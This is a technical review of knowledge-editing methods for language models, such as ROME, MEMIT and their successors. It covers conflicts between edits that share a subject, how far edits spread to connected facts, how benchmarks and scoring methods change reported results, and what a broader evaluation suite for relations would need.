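When two successive ROME edits share a key k, the first sets the output for k to v₁ and the second changes it to v₂. The final output is v₂, whatever v₁ was, so the first edit survives only if v₂ happens to support it too.

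MEMIT makes its edits together, but they still conflict. Suppose a batch contains m edits of one subject, which require the output changes r₁ to rₘ. Substituting m copies of k into MEMIT's formula gives

Δk = [c / (1 + mc)] × (r₁ + … + rₘ)

where c = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. The fraction is always smaller than 1/m, so the output moves by at most the average of the requested changes.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the target change is (4, 0) for a new father and (0, 4) for a new employer. Each edit works if its own coordinate reaches at least 3. MEMIT moves the output by at most (2, 2), so both edits fail, although (4, 4) would have satisfied both. This happens because MEMIT computes each value as if the other edit didn't exist. Spreading the edits over more layers doesn't fix the problem, because they share a key in every layer.

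When the relation comes first, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is", the keys can differ. How much an editor can use this difference depends on how it computes the keys. The published formulas for ROME and MEMIT use random text followed by the subject, which leaves out the relation.

The relation must then enter through the value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that the edited relation can be identified from the weights after a ROME edit. Newer editors also separate the subject from the relation in this way. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) still encode the subject in the key and the relation and object in the value, but they remove from the key whatever many subjects have in common, so that an edit disturbs fewer other subjects.

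### Changing several facts about one subject

This conflict rarely arises in tests on CounterFact, because the dataset averages only 1.1 facts per subject. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, isolated it with 100 invented facts, each with a different relation. In one version, all the facts are about John Smith. In the other, the relations and objects are the same, but each fact is about a different person. They also tested their own method, MEMIT-Merge, which searches for a single value, like (4, 4) in the example, that satisfies all the edits to a subject. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked on their own prompts when the researchers made all 100 together.

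| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

The first two columns differ only in their subjects, which is strong evidence that sharing a subject causes the failures. Few people would change 100 facts about one person, but MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two edits to the same subject and was below 50% with ten.

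Dong, Shen and Xia also measured the distances between keys in the smaller Qwen model. With prompts such as "John Smith's father is", the average distance was 0, as the derivation requires. When the relation came first, the average was 10.5, compared with about 26 between different people. Edits worked better when the keys were further apart.

Word order also affects how well an edit works on reworded prompts. The edited prompts put the subject first and the reworded ones put the relation first, which changes the key. In GPT-J, MEMIT-Merge's success rate for edits about John Smith fell from 51% on the edited prompts to 32% on the reworded ones.

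Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, built a larger benchmark called S2RKE, with 22,064 edits covering 4,503 subjects and 43 relations, and at least three edits per subject. They tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. ROME, MEMIT and a variant called PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods changed little, but they were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to decline.

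To check whether later edits damage earlier ones, Duan and colleagues made a series of edits and then retested the first. The first edit did much worse when the last edit had the same subject than when it had a different one. This matches the derivation's prediction for ROME, in which the last value replaces the first. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two edits of the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

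Solving the conflict on the edited prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can use the new fact elsewhere. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models with MEMIT-Merge edits could often complete the original statement but failed when a user asked for the same fact in a question or instruction. They explain this by comparing two lengths. The tolerance radius is the largest amount of random noise that the edited value can absorb before the model starts to lose the new answer. The activation deviation is how far the edit's contribution moves when a new wording changes the key from k to k̃:

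D = ‖ΔW(k̃ − k)‖

On 200 samples from S2RKE, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average radius was 92.9 for edits of isolated facts and 23.3 for joint edits of one subject. The average deviation was 26.1, slightly more than the radius for joint edits. Liu, Si and colleagues attribute the deviation to the matrix C, which is meant to protect other facts, because its inverse magnifies differences between keys in directions that vary little in ordinary text. Replacing C with the identity matrix lowered the deviation to 17.4.

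The smaller radius is good evidence that joint edits are more fragile. The comparison between 26.1 and 23.3 is weaker evidence, partly because both are averages. The radius is also measured with noise in random directions, whereas a joint edit of one subject with a single shared key has rank one, so rewording can only strengthen or weaken the edit's own vector. This may disrupt a value more or less than random noise of the same length.

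RoSE uses the identity matrix and also optimises each value on several wordings. The table shows success rates in percent on S2RKE for prompts written as instruction-style questions. AlphaEdit is another variant of MEMIT, designed to disturb existing facts less.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, edited fact | Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrase | Llama-3.1-8B, edited fact | Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
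| No edit | 26.0 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 44.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 75.1 | 58.5 |
| RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 87.3 | 66.9 |

Models already score well above zero without an edit, so MEMIT's 44.4% on Llama paraphrases is an improvement of only about three points. RoSE scores highest, though some of its lead may come from exposure to varied wordings. Removing either of RoSE's two components lowered its scores.

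*EAMET* (2025) presents another editor that avoids the decline. The paper tests it with 10,000 simultaneous edits from zsRE, a dataset of factual questions, in three models with about 7 billion parameters. As the number of facts per subject rose, EAMET's success stayed stable while that of the other methods fell. So a shared key doesn't have to reduce an editor's success, at least for the numbers of facts per subject in that dataset.

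### Which relations are hardest to edit?

The most direct evidence on individual relations comes from the original MEMIT paper. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues took the 27 CounterFact relations with at least 300 facts each and tested them separately, making 300 edits per relation. For every relation, MEMIT had a better overall score than fine-tuning and MEND, which trains a second network to propose the changes. But some relations were harder to edit than others, and an athlete's sport was hard to change with any of the methods. The researchers showed these scores only in charts, without exact values.

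Sport's place at the bottom is surprising, because it was among the easier factual relations for GPT-J's linear maps, and edits computed from the inverted map usually worked. But those edits change a vector only during the current run, so they can't damage answers about other athletes, while MEMIT changes the weights and so affects every later prompt. For sports, and for the companies that own products, there was a tradeoff between making MEMIT's edits work on reworded prompts and leaving similar subjects unchanged. This may be because athletes have unusually similar keys, so an edit to one affects the others. Comparing the similarity of keys within each relation would test this.

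Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to edit pairs of relations together, in batches of up to 700 edits. The two relations in a pair had either the same or different kinds of subject, and either the same or different kinds of object. In all four combinations, the score was close to the average of the two relations' separate scores. Different relations therefore seem to interfere very little in MEMIT when the edits are to different subjects, although they interfere badly when the edits are all to the same subject.

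Even a single edit can damage the subject's other relations, since they share the subject's key. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) tested this by comparing MEMIT with RETS, a relation-focused editing method, on 1,000 single edits in GPT2-XL. The paper's relation specificity score measures whether other facts about the edited subject survive, and its subject specificity score measures whether facts about other subjects do.

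| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Subject specificity | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20.2 | 22.0 | 78.7 | 100.0 |
| MEMIT | 94.9 | 79.5 | 77.4 | 61.3 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 79.3 |

RETS protected the subject's other relations better, but it did more damage to other subjects and worked less well on rewordings. MEMIT has roughly the opposite weakness. A key that mostly identifies the subject is shared across that subject's relations, and one that mostly identifies the relation would be shared across subjects, so an editor would need a key that depends on both to avoid both problems.

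Later work adds little about which relations are hard to edit. S2RKE has about 500 edits per relation on average, enough for a useful breakdown by relation, but Duan and colleagues report only combined scores. The main results for RoSE and SUIT are also averages, and an average such as RoSE's 87% on S2RKE could hide a few relations for which edits almost always fail. Dong, Shen and Xia used 100 relations but only one fact for each, so their data can't separate a difficult relation from a difficult fact.

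### Does a successful edit show where the model stored the fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues took the success of ROME as support for their account of how models store facts. They tried edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and success on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to the layers identified by causal tracing. This was a reasonable check, because the tracing could have pointed to layers where editing didn't work.

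*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layer where tracing localises a fact doesn't predict the layer where editing works best. This is evidence against using tracing to choose a layer for a particular fact, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with the averages in the ROME paper. Suppose that editing works best around layer 18 for nearly all facts, while their traces peak anywhere from layer 10 to layer 25. The average trace could still peak near layer 18, even though a single fact's trace wouldn't help to choose the layer for editing it.

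An edit can work at a layer that didn't originally store the fact, partly because later layers receive only the sum in the residual stream. If layer 15 originally supplied "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can still add a vector strong enough to make the model output "Paris" instead. ROME searches for such a vector while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The old information may still be there, outweighed by the new. Meng, Bau and colleagues, who developed ROME, conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could store any given fact equally well. If they are right, a successful edit at one of those layers doesn't show which layer held the fact before.

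The choice of words to trace also matters. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced the relation words instead of the subject words, and edited the fifth feedforward layer. Tracing the subject and tracing the relation can reveal different steps of the same recall, so neither identifies a single location for the fact.

Tracing each relation separately is therefore less useful than it sounds for editing many relations. A better way to choose a layer is to make trial edits at several layers for each relation and compare the results on held-out facts.

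A successful edit shows that the model can use information written where the edit was made. If a ROME edit still works when the prompt is reworded, later layers must be using the subject's vector to produce the answer, which is evidence about how recall works. Finding out where the original fact came from requires a different experiment. Researchers would have to remove what a layer contributes for the Space Needle, without writing anything in its place, and check whether the model can no longer answer that the Space Needle is in Seattle but can still answer that it is a tower.

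## What can knowledge-editing datasets test?

A knowledge-editing dataset lists facts to change in a model and questions to ask it afterwards. The questions determine what a high score means. If they only reword the edited fact, a perfect score shows that the model gives the new answer to several wordings, but not that it has changed its answers to other questions that depend on the fact.

Most papers report three scores. Efficacy, or reliability, measures success on the edited prompt. Paraphrase generalisation, or generality, measures success on rewordings of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Some newer datasets also count connected facts under generality, so generality scores from different datasets aren't always comparable.

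### What the datasets contain

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared four established datasets. The table lists each dataset's number of usable examples and default scoring method.

| Dataset | Examples | Questions beyond the edited prompt | Default scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 19,086 | Rewordings, unrelated facts | Share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first |
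| CounterFact | 21,919 | Rewordings, similar subjects | Whether the new object is more probable than the old one |
| MQuAKE | 3,000 | Questions that need several facts | Whether the generated text contains the new answer |
| RippleEdits | 4,655 | Connected facts, facts that should survive | Whether the generated text contains the right answer |

zsRE consists of factual questions and answers. It proved too easy, because unedited models often already favour the answer that the edit is supposed to teach them. CounterFact avoids this by making every edit false. One example moves the composer Leonardo Balada's workplace from Pittsburgh to Paris. Its tests include a reworded prompt with an irrelevant sentence in front, and a neighbour prompt about the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who also worked in Pittsburgh and should stay there. When Pohl and colleagues scored both datasets token by token, the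 unedited GPT-J got 27.8% on zsRE and 9.5% on CounterFact.

CounterFact has hundreds of facts for many of its relations, which is enough to compare the relations, as the original MEMIT paper did. But papers usually report one average for the whole dataset.

Both datasets can test whether an editor changes a fact and leaves similar facts alone. MQuAKE tests whether the model can also reason with the new fact. In one example, two false edits change the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship to British and Britain's head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa, the president of Zimbabwe. When asked who is head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen, the model should then answer Mnangagwa. RippleEdits covers more kinds of connection between facts, including inverse relations and other names for the subject. It also tests whether adding one object to a one-to-many relation makes the model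 forget the others.

In June 2026, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to generate questions about connected facts automatically. They collected facts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and ran a program that searches them for rules such as

spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) → nationality(Y, Z)

A language model then wrote questions from the rules and the facts. If an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the rule that spouses share a nationality implies that the edited model should call her husband Australian too. The rule is usually true, but people don't change nationality whenever their spouses do, so a model marked wrong on this question may have given the more sensible answer.

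The sample questions in the paper have worse problems. One rule concerns pages that share a thumbnail image, but its question is about Carl Sagan's occupation, which the rule can't help answer. Another question's answer lists Cornell as Sagan's college, although he studied in Chicago and taught at Cornell. The procedure also takes its answers from the DBpedia facts instead of deriving them from the edit, so a question may not depend on the edit.

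### A new prime minister

In July 2024, Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. Suppose an editing method writes this change into a model that still names Sunak. The table shows questions in the style of each dataset, with the right answers before and after the edit.

| Style | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, edited fact | Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
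| zsRE, reworded | Who leads the British government? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| zsRE, unrelated | When was the clock tower built in London? | 1859 | 1859 |
| MQuAKE | Who is the spouse of the British prime minister? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer |
| RippleEdits, inverse | Which country has Keir Starmer as its prime minister? | None | United Kingdom |
| RippleEdits, unchanged | What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |
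| Logical rules | Which party governs the United Kingdom? | Conservative | Labour |

The last question assumes a rule that the prime minister's party governs the country.

CounterFact is missing from the table because this edit doesn't fit its format. The format requires a false new object, which could be Emmanuel Macron. It also requires a neighbour prompt about another subject with the same original object, as Rovelli shares Pittsburgh with Balada, but no other country had Sunak as its prime minister. Editing the head of state would work, since Canada has the same king. The format therefore suits relations in which several subjects share an object, but is awkward for one-to-one relations such as companies and their chief executives, which are among the hardest cases for linear maps. A good locality score on CounterFact is weak evidence about how an edit to a one-to-one relation would behave.

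The example also shows why it matters what the model had learned before the edit. GPT-J, which many editing papers still use, came out in 2021, over a year before Sunak took office. An edit from Sunak to Starmer would replace whatever answer GPT-J gave before, so Sunak's name would be no use as the "old object" in scoring. GPT-J may also be unable to name Starmer's wife, in which case it would fail the MQuAKE question even after a perfect edit. A failure on a connected fact doesn't show that the edit failed to spread unless the model could already recall the other facts in the chain.

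### How well do edits spread?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UniEdit*, built a much larger dataset from Wikidata. Each generality question contains the whole edited fact somewhere in a chain, and it may combine several steps, inverse relations and other names. Locality questions contain only part of the edited fact, or none of it. These are the scores in percent for six of the seven editors they tested:

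| Method | GPT-J, edited fact | GPT-J, generality | Llama-3.1-8B, edited fact | Llama-3.1-8B, generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.3 | 33.0 | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 69.0 |
| ROME | 99.0 | 45.3 | 75.8 | 51.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 43.9 | 84.1 | 55.1 |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 33.2 | 99.9 | 51.9 |
| IKE | 99.8 | 79.1 | 93.5 | 89.5 |
| SERAC | 99.2 | 81.3 | 99.0 | 83.7 |

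GRACE stores edits outside the original weights and applies them when an input closely resembles the edited prompt. IKE adds the new fact and worked examples to the prompt, and SERAC sends relevant questions to a separately trained model.

The scores in this table need to be compared with the unedited scores. AlphaEdit's 55.1% in Llama is only about three points better than making no edit, so it does not mean that half the edits spread. ROME scored slightly worse than no edit. IKE and SERAC did far better but disturbed other facts more. Their locality in Llama was 81% and 84%, compared with 95% for ROME and 99% for AlphaEdit.

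These generality averages combine simple rewordings with harder questions, so they don't show which kind caused the failures. Chen and colleagues found that most editors did worse as questions became more complex, for example when a question combined an inverse relation with several steps and other names. They show inverse-relation scores only in charts, without exact values, so it is hard to say how much inversion alone lowers performance.

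ROME is likely to fail on inverse questions because it stores the new value under the subject's key. "Which country has Keir Starmer as its prime minister?" doesn't mention the United Kingdom, so the edited layer receives different keys, and its output for them should barely change. The same property protects unrelated facts from the edit.

A model may fail multi-step questions for a different reason. To name the prime minister's wife, it must first identify the prime minister as Starmer and then retrieve a fact about him. If it identifies Starmer only in the later layers, the early layers that normally add facts about a subject have already run. When the prompt contains the new fact, those early layers can process Starmer's name like any other subject.

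Pohl and colleagues also found that putting facts in the prompt helped with such questions, though the gain was smaller. They made 16 edits at a time in GPT-J and counted an answer as correct if the generated text contained the right answer. On MQuAKE, the unedited model scored 5.0%, MEMIT scored 15.3%, and an editor that put all the new facts in the prompt scored 19.8%. A version that retrieved the four most relevant facts for each question scored 21.3%. Edits therefore carry over to some of these questions, but every method still got most answers wrong.

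On RippleEdits, with the same scoring, the unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, higher than every editor (47.5% to 53.7%). RippleEdits includes questions that test for forgetting, which an unedited model answers perfectly by design. If an editor gains on connected facts but loses the same amount on facts it should have left alone, its total score stays the same.

The results from the logical-rules benchmark are harder to interpret. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-2 and report scores up to 24 points higher on edited facts than on facts linked to them by logical rules. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT2-large on questions from MLaKE, a dataset of fact chains from Wikipedia. Word overlap with the right answer was 24.6% for edited facts and 0.5% for linked ones.

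But many of the direct edits failed too. After ROME edits, models gave exact answers to at most 7.6% of questions about edited facts on MLaKE, and to none on MQuAKE. An edit that fails on its own question can't show whether successful edits spread. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, had more word overlap on connected facts (14.3%) than on the MLaKE facts it had edited (1.3%), which is easier to explain if many of the connected answers don't depend on the edits.

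Edits can also fail to carry over from text to pictures. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited models that produce both text and pictures. For example, they might change an apple's colour to blue in text, then ask for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. In their best combination of model and editor, 76.3% of the edits worked in text, but only 18.5% of the pictures showed the new fact.

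### How scoring changes the result

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editors on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Under the usual scoring, average efficacy was about 96% on both zsRE and CounterFact. When the model had to answer as it would for a real user, the average fell to 44% on zsRE and 56% on CounterFact. On QAEdit, their own dataset of general-knowledge questions that the unedited models had got wrong, the average fell from 96% to 39%.

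To find the causes, they varied the parts of the procedure separately, using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE is an editor that stores new facts in a separate memory.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
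| Another model judges the answer right or wrong | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

The third row removes teacher forcing, the practice of giving the model the correct earlier tokens when testing each later one. Suppose the right answer is "Keir Starmer", with one token per name, but the model would have answered "Rishi Sunak". With teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong, but the scorer supplies "Keir" before testing the second. If the model then predicts "Starmer", it gets half the marks, even though both tokens of its own answer would have been wrong.

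In the fourth row, the scorer marks the whole answer right or wrong instead of giving partial marks. In the last row, the scorer no longer cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. When the models could continue, they often repeated themselves or added something false. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

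This last change causes the largest drop, but how much it matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone using the model needs a usable answer, so ROME's 55.6% is the relevant figure. The 78.3% may be more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether the edit made the model retrieve a new object, because an answer that starts correctly and then rambles is still a success. The sizes of the drops also depend on the order of the changes.

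The overall averages exaggerate the problem for some editors. GRACE scored below 2% on QAEdit under realistic scoring in all three models, and WISE never exceeded 22%. Excluding them raises the average from 39% to 56%. But for ROME and MEMIT, sequential editing was far more damaging than the change in scoring. After 1,000 sequential edits, no model edited with either method answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. A version of fine-tuning still averaged 40.5%.

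Changing the scoring method can also reverse a ranking. With GPT-J on CounterFact, Pohl and colleagues found that MEMIT was the best of four editors when they compared the probabilities of the old and new objects. It was third when they searched the generated text for the new object, and last when they checked the answer token by token. Comparing the two probabilities is the most lenient of these tests. An edit that changes "Pittsburgh" to "Paris" counts as a success if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 3% and "Pittsburgh" 2%, even if it would answer "London".

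Searching the generated text for the target answer also produces false successes. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the target was "Rome". One edited model continued with "the Italian Parliament" and a short biography, which was counted as correct because it gave Rome as his birthplace. Pohl and colleagues found that such false matches became more common once the generated text was longer than about 30 tokens.

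Gao and colleagues also still use first-token scoring for text edits. A model that named Keir Hardie as prime minister instead of Keir Starmer could pass, because both names start with "Keir".

Scores on reworded prompts depend on how the dataset rewords them. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ROME's usual score on rewordings was between 72% and 97% on zsRE, but between 42% and 47% on CounterFact. ROME's original score of 99.1% on CounterFact rewordings came from comparing two probabilities. Yang and colleagues also used newer models and a slightly revised ROME, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference between the two CounterFact results. Still, a "generalisation" score is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the scoring method.

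An average can also hide poor results on an entire relation. Suppose a dataset has 900 edits to people's nationalities, of which 95% work, and 100 edits to companies' chief executives, of which 5% work. The average success rate is 86% over all edits, or 50% if each relation gets equal weight. Neither average shows that the editor almost always fails on chief executives.

### New editors on the same datasets

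Researchers still rely on the older datasets despite these problems. In April 2026, *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim) introduced LightEdit, which retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the prompt and makes the old answer less likely. The paper tested LightEdit on zsRE, CounterFact and RippleEdits. On RippleEdits, LightEdit and AlphaEdit both scored 98% on the edited facts, but LightEdit scored 96% on generality and AlphaEdit scored 48%. The paper defines generality using paraphrased prompts, so this gap may not measure how well the edits spread to connected facts.

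*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, June 2026) uses zsRE as its main test of factual edits. Its method chooses which layers to change separately for each edit. After 1,000 successive edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its efficacy was 91%, compared with 76% for AlphaEdit. It mostly chose later layers, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit always change the same early ones. These choices could help show whether relations differ in where editing works best. However, the paper reports only how often LOKI chose each layer over all the edits, so readers can't tell whether it chooses different layers for a person's employer than for a film's director.

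Park and colleagues likewise tested SUIT on CounterFact and zsRE. Gao and colleagues took their 2,007 relation edits from CounterFact and MQuAKE, but kept only relations that a picture can show, such as locations and occupations, and dropped others, including citizenship and native language. A new benchmark can therefore cover an even narrower range of relations than the datasets it draws on.

Testing new editors on the same datasets as old ones makes the two groups easier to compare, but it can't show whether an improvement extends to relations that none of those datasets contain.

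### Can the datasets test a mechanism?

Questions about facts connected to an edited fact can test a proposed mechanism if the mechanism predicts which answers should change. For instance, ROME's use of the subject's key predicts failures on inverse questions, which give the object and ask for the subject. Such failures don't show that the unedited model stores the two directions separately, because the researcher chose where to write the new fact.

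A more general problem is that these studies share relations. Of the 26 factual relations in the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues used for linear maps, 20 came from CounterFact. Rohweder and colleagues, Christ and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all reused relations from the Hernandez dataset, while Geva and colleagues took their questions directly from CounterFact. If linear maps, attention patterns and edits all worked for landmarks and their countries, the agreement would be useful evidence about that one relation, but it wouldn't count as three independent samples of relations. If CounterFact overrepresents relations that are easy to recall, all of these studies may share its bias.

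Wider datasets reduce this risk, though their sizes can be misleading. UniEdit has 311,000 entries in 25 subject areas, such as biology and computer science. Chen and colleagues started with Wikidata's 12,300 properties, which correspond roughly to relations, and kept about 2,400 after removing those that point to images, web addresses and the like. They sampled from these relations, so the finished dataset may not include all of them. If it included all 2,400 equally often, each would have about 130 entries.

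The facts are probably spread very unevenly across relations. Chen and colleagues balanced the subject areas, then picked one fact at random for each sampled entity. Relations that are common in Wikidata will therefore appear often, and rare ones may hardly appear. They also report results by subject area, not by relation. Efficacy varied little between areas, while generality was higher in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences. Each area contains many relations, so this difference could come from the relations, the fame of the entities or both.

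In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a dataset of more than 500,000 question–answer pairs based on real changes to Wikidata. They designed it to grow automatically as Wikidata changes, which makes it a good test of whether an editor can keep a model up to date. But having many pairs doesn't mean it covers many relations, and real changes are unlikely to cover relations evenly. People change jobs and countries change leaders, but a person's recorded birthplace changes only when someone adds or corrects it.

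Even a large sample from Wikidata would leave out some relations that matter for theories of recall, such as past tenses and antonyms. The main editing datasets concentrate on facts about people, places, organisations and works. They can't be used to test whether a method that edits someone's employer could also edit the past tense of a verb, or whether both edits should be made in the same layers.

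Knowledge-editing datasets also rarely separate the properties that might explain why relations differ, such as cardinality and fame. Unlike S2RKE, CounterFact has too few facts per subject to compare relations on the same subjects. It also matters whether the model had learned the old fact, because only then does the old fact compete with the new one. In QAEdit, every edit starts from a wrong answer, while an edit in CounterFact may overwrite a fact the model had learned well or one it had never learned.

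One-to-many relations are the hardest to fit into these datasets, because the standard edit replaces one object with another and so assumes that the subject has only one. If an edit changes "Apple makes the iPhone" to "Apple makes the Walkman", it isn't clear whether the model should stop naming the iPhone or still name the Mac. The questions about forgetting in RippleEdits address part of this problem. Chen and colleagues partly avoided it in UniEdit by excluding intermediate steps with several possible answers from their chains. This keeps the multi-step questions clear, but they can't test how an edit spreads through such a step.

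## What would a broad evaluation suite need?

Some fact-probing datasets, which measure how much a language model knows, cover far more relations than most studies of linear maps or knowledge edits have used. These datasets test only whether a model gives the right answer, not how it produces it, but a suite for testing mechanisms could still reuse their facts, prompts and scoring methods.

### What the existing datasets supply

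The best-known benchmark is LAMA, from 2019. Most research uses its subset of 41 Wikidata relations. LAMA allows only single-token answers, which rules out many facts. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) found that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits 88% of country names into several tokens.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) is much broader, with 234 Wikidata relations. Answers can have any length, some are numbers, and a question can have up to ten correct answers. The best F1 score was 52.9% on LAMA but only 17.6% on KAMEL, and scores for individual KAMEL relations ranged from 0 to 93%.

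Wiland and colleagues built BEAR from KAMEL's relations, discarding about two-thirds of them. They dropped relations whose facts change often, such as where people live, and relations for which Wikidata's lists are incomplete, such as what objects are made of. They kept only facts with one correct answer and made every answer equally common within its relation. BEAR is much cleaner than KAMEL, but it contains no one-to-many or many-to-many relations.

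Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, provide a record of the models' training text, which the other datasets lack. They trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities that each passage mentions.

| | LAMA | KAMEL | BEAR | LMEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 41 | 234 | 60 (78 in the larger version) | No set of its own |
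| Test questions | 31,479 | 46,800 | 7,731 (40,916) | Taken from other datasets |
| Answers longer than one token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions with several correct answers | 1,035, but only one answer counts | 4,296 | None | Not reported |
| Counts from the training text | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these datasets is enough by itself. The relations in LAMA, KAMEL and BEAR come from Wikidata, so a suite would have to take antonyms and past tenses from another source, such as BATS. Hernandez and colleagues cover some word relations, but they name numerical and physical relations as gaps in their set of 47.

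### Choosing the relations

A suite should vary the properties that might explain why a mechanism works for one relation and fails for another. The last column of the table shows what researchers have already done and what is an inference.

| Property | Example of a contrast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality | A country's capital, a person's nationality, a country's official languages | Wiland and colleagues classify relations this way |
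| Number of possible answers | A person's gender, occupation and mother | Rohweder and colleagues found that it affects linear maps |
| Subject and object type | The country of a landmark and of a food | Christ and colleagues built such groups |
| Frequency in the training text | The mothers of famous and obscure people | Gottesman and colleagues supply counts; the contrast is inferred |
| Direction | Company to chief executive, and the reverse | Inferred |
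| Kind of knowledge | Facts, common sense and word forms | Hernandez and colleagues included all three |

A suite can't realistically cover every combination of properties. Four cardinalities, three sizes of answer set, three levels of frequency, two directions and three kinds of knowledge already make 216 combinations, and some can't exist, such as a large one-to-one relation with only two possible answers. Keeping the properties from varying together matters more. Chief executives, for example, are both numerous and rarely mentioned. Matched pairs would help separate such properties. The gender and mother relations can have the same subjects but very different numbers of answers, and reversing the chief executive relation keeps the same pairs of names and co-occurrence counts.

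A broad evaluation suite should measure each relation's cardinality rather than assign it a label such as many-to-many. Wiland and colleagues count 34 of LAMA's 41 relations as many-to-many, yet only about 3% of the benchmark's questions have several correct answers. A few exceptions may be enough to change a relation's label. Reporting the average number of objects per subject and of subjects per object would avoid this problem.

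Frequency is difficult to measure because names are ambiguous and passages don't always use them. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the team may just call it "the team". When Gottesman and colleagues retrieved passages by their entity labels, at least 97% of the results were about the right entity. As they retrieved more passages, that share fell to 84% for a search on the exact standard name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names. They used another language model to judge the results.

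These labels cover only Wikipedia, so they give complete counts only for models trained on nothing else. The LMEnt models are also small and recall few rare facts. They answered up to 7.4% of questions correctly on PopQA, a dataset dominated by obscure facts, but up to 66% when the subject and answer often appeared together. Using these models would therefore give good frequency data but leave few obscure facts on which to test a recall mechanism.

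### Removing misleading questions

Many studies score only the first token of an answer, which often isn't enough to identify the answer. Rohweder and colleagues call this the problem of semantically weak first tokens. They define a relation's collapse rate as the share of its distinct objects that have the same first token as another object. In the Hernandez dataset, they report collapse rates of 61% for people's mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities. The rate exceeds 25% for 6 of the 47 relations.

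A suite would need to state exactly how it calculates this rate. Suppose the answers are John Smith, John Brown and Mary Jones, and each first name is one token. Two of the three answers share a first token, so the rate is 67% under the stated definition. Another method is to divide the number of different first tokens by the number of answers and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 2/3, or 33%. The published figure for mothers seems to use this second method, since the dataset has 962 mothers with 380 different first tokens in GPT-J's tokenizer, and 1 − 380/962 is 60%.

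The rate also depends on the model's tokenizer. Hernandez and colleagues list 15 birth years of presidents. These years have nine different first tokens in GPT-J but only one in LLaMA-13B, because LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into digits and every year starts with 1. Researchers should therefore calculate the rate separately for each tokenizer.

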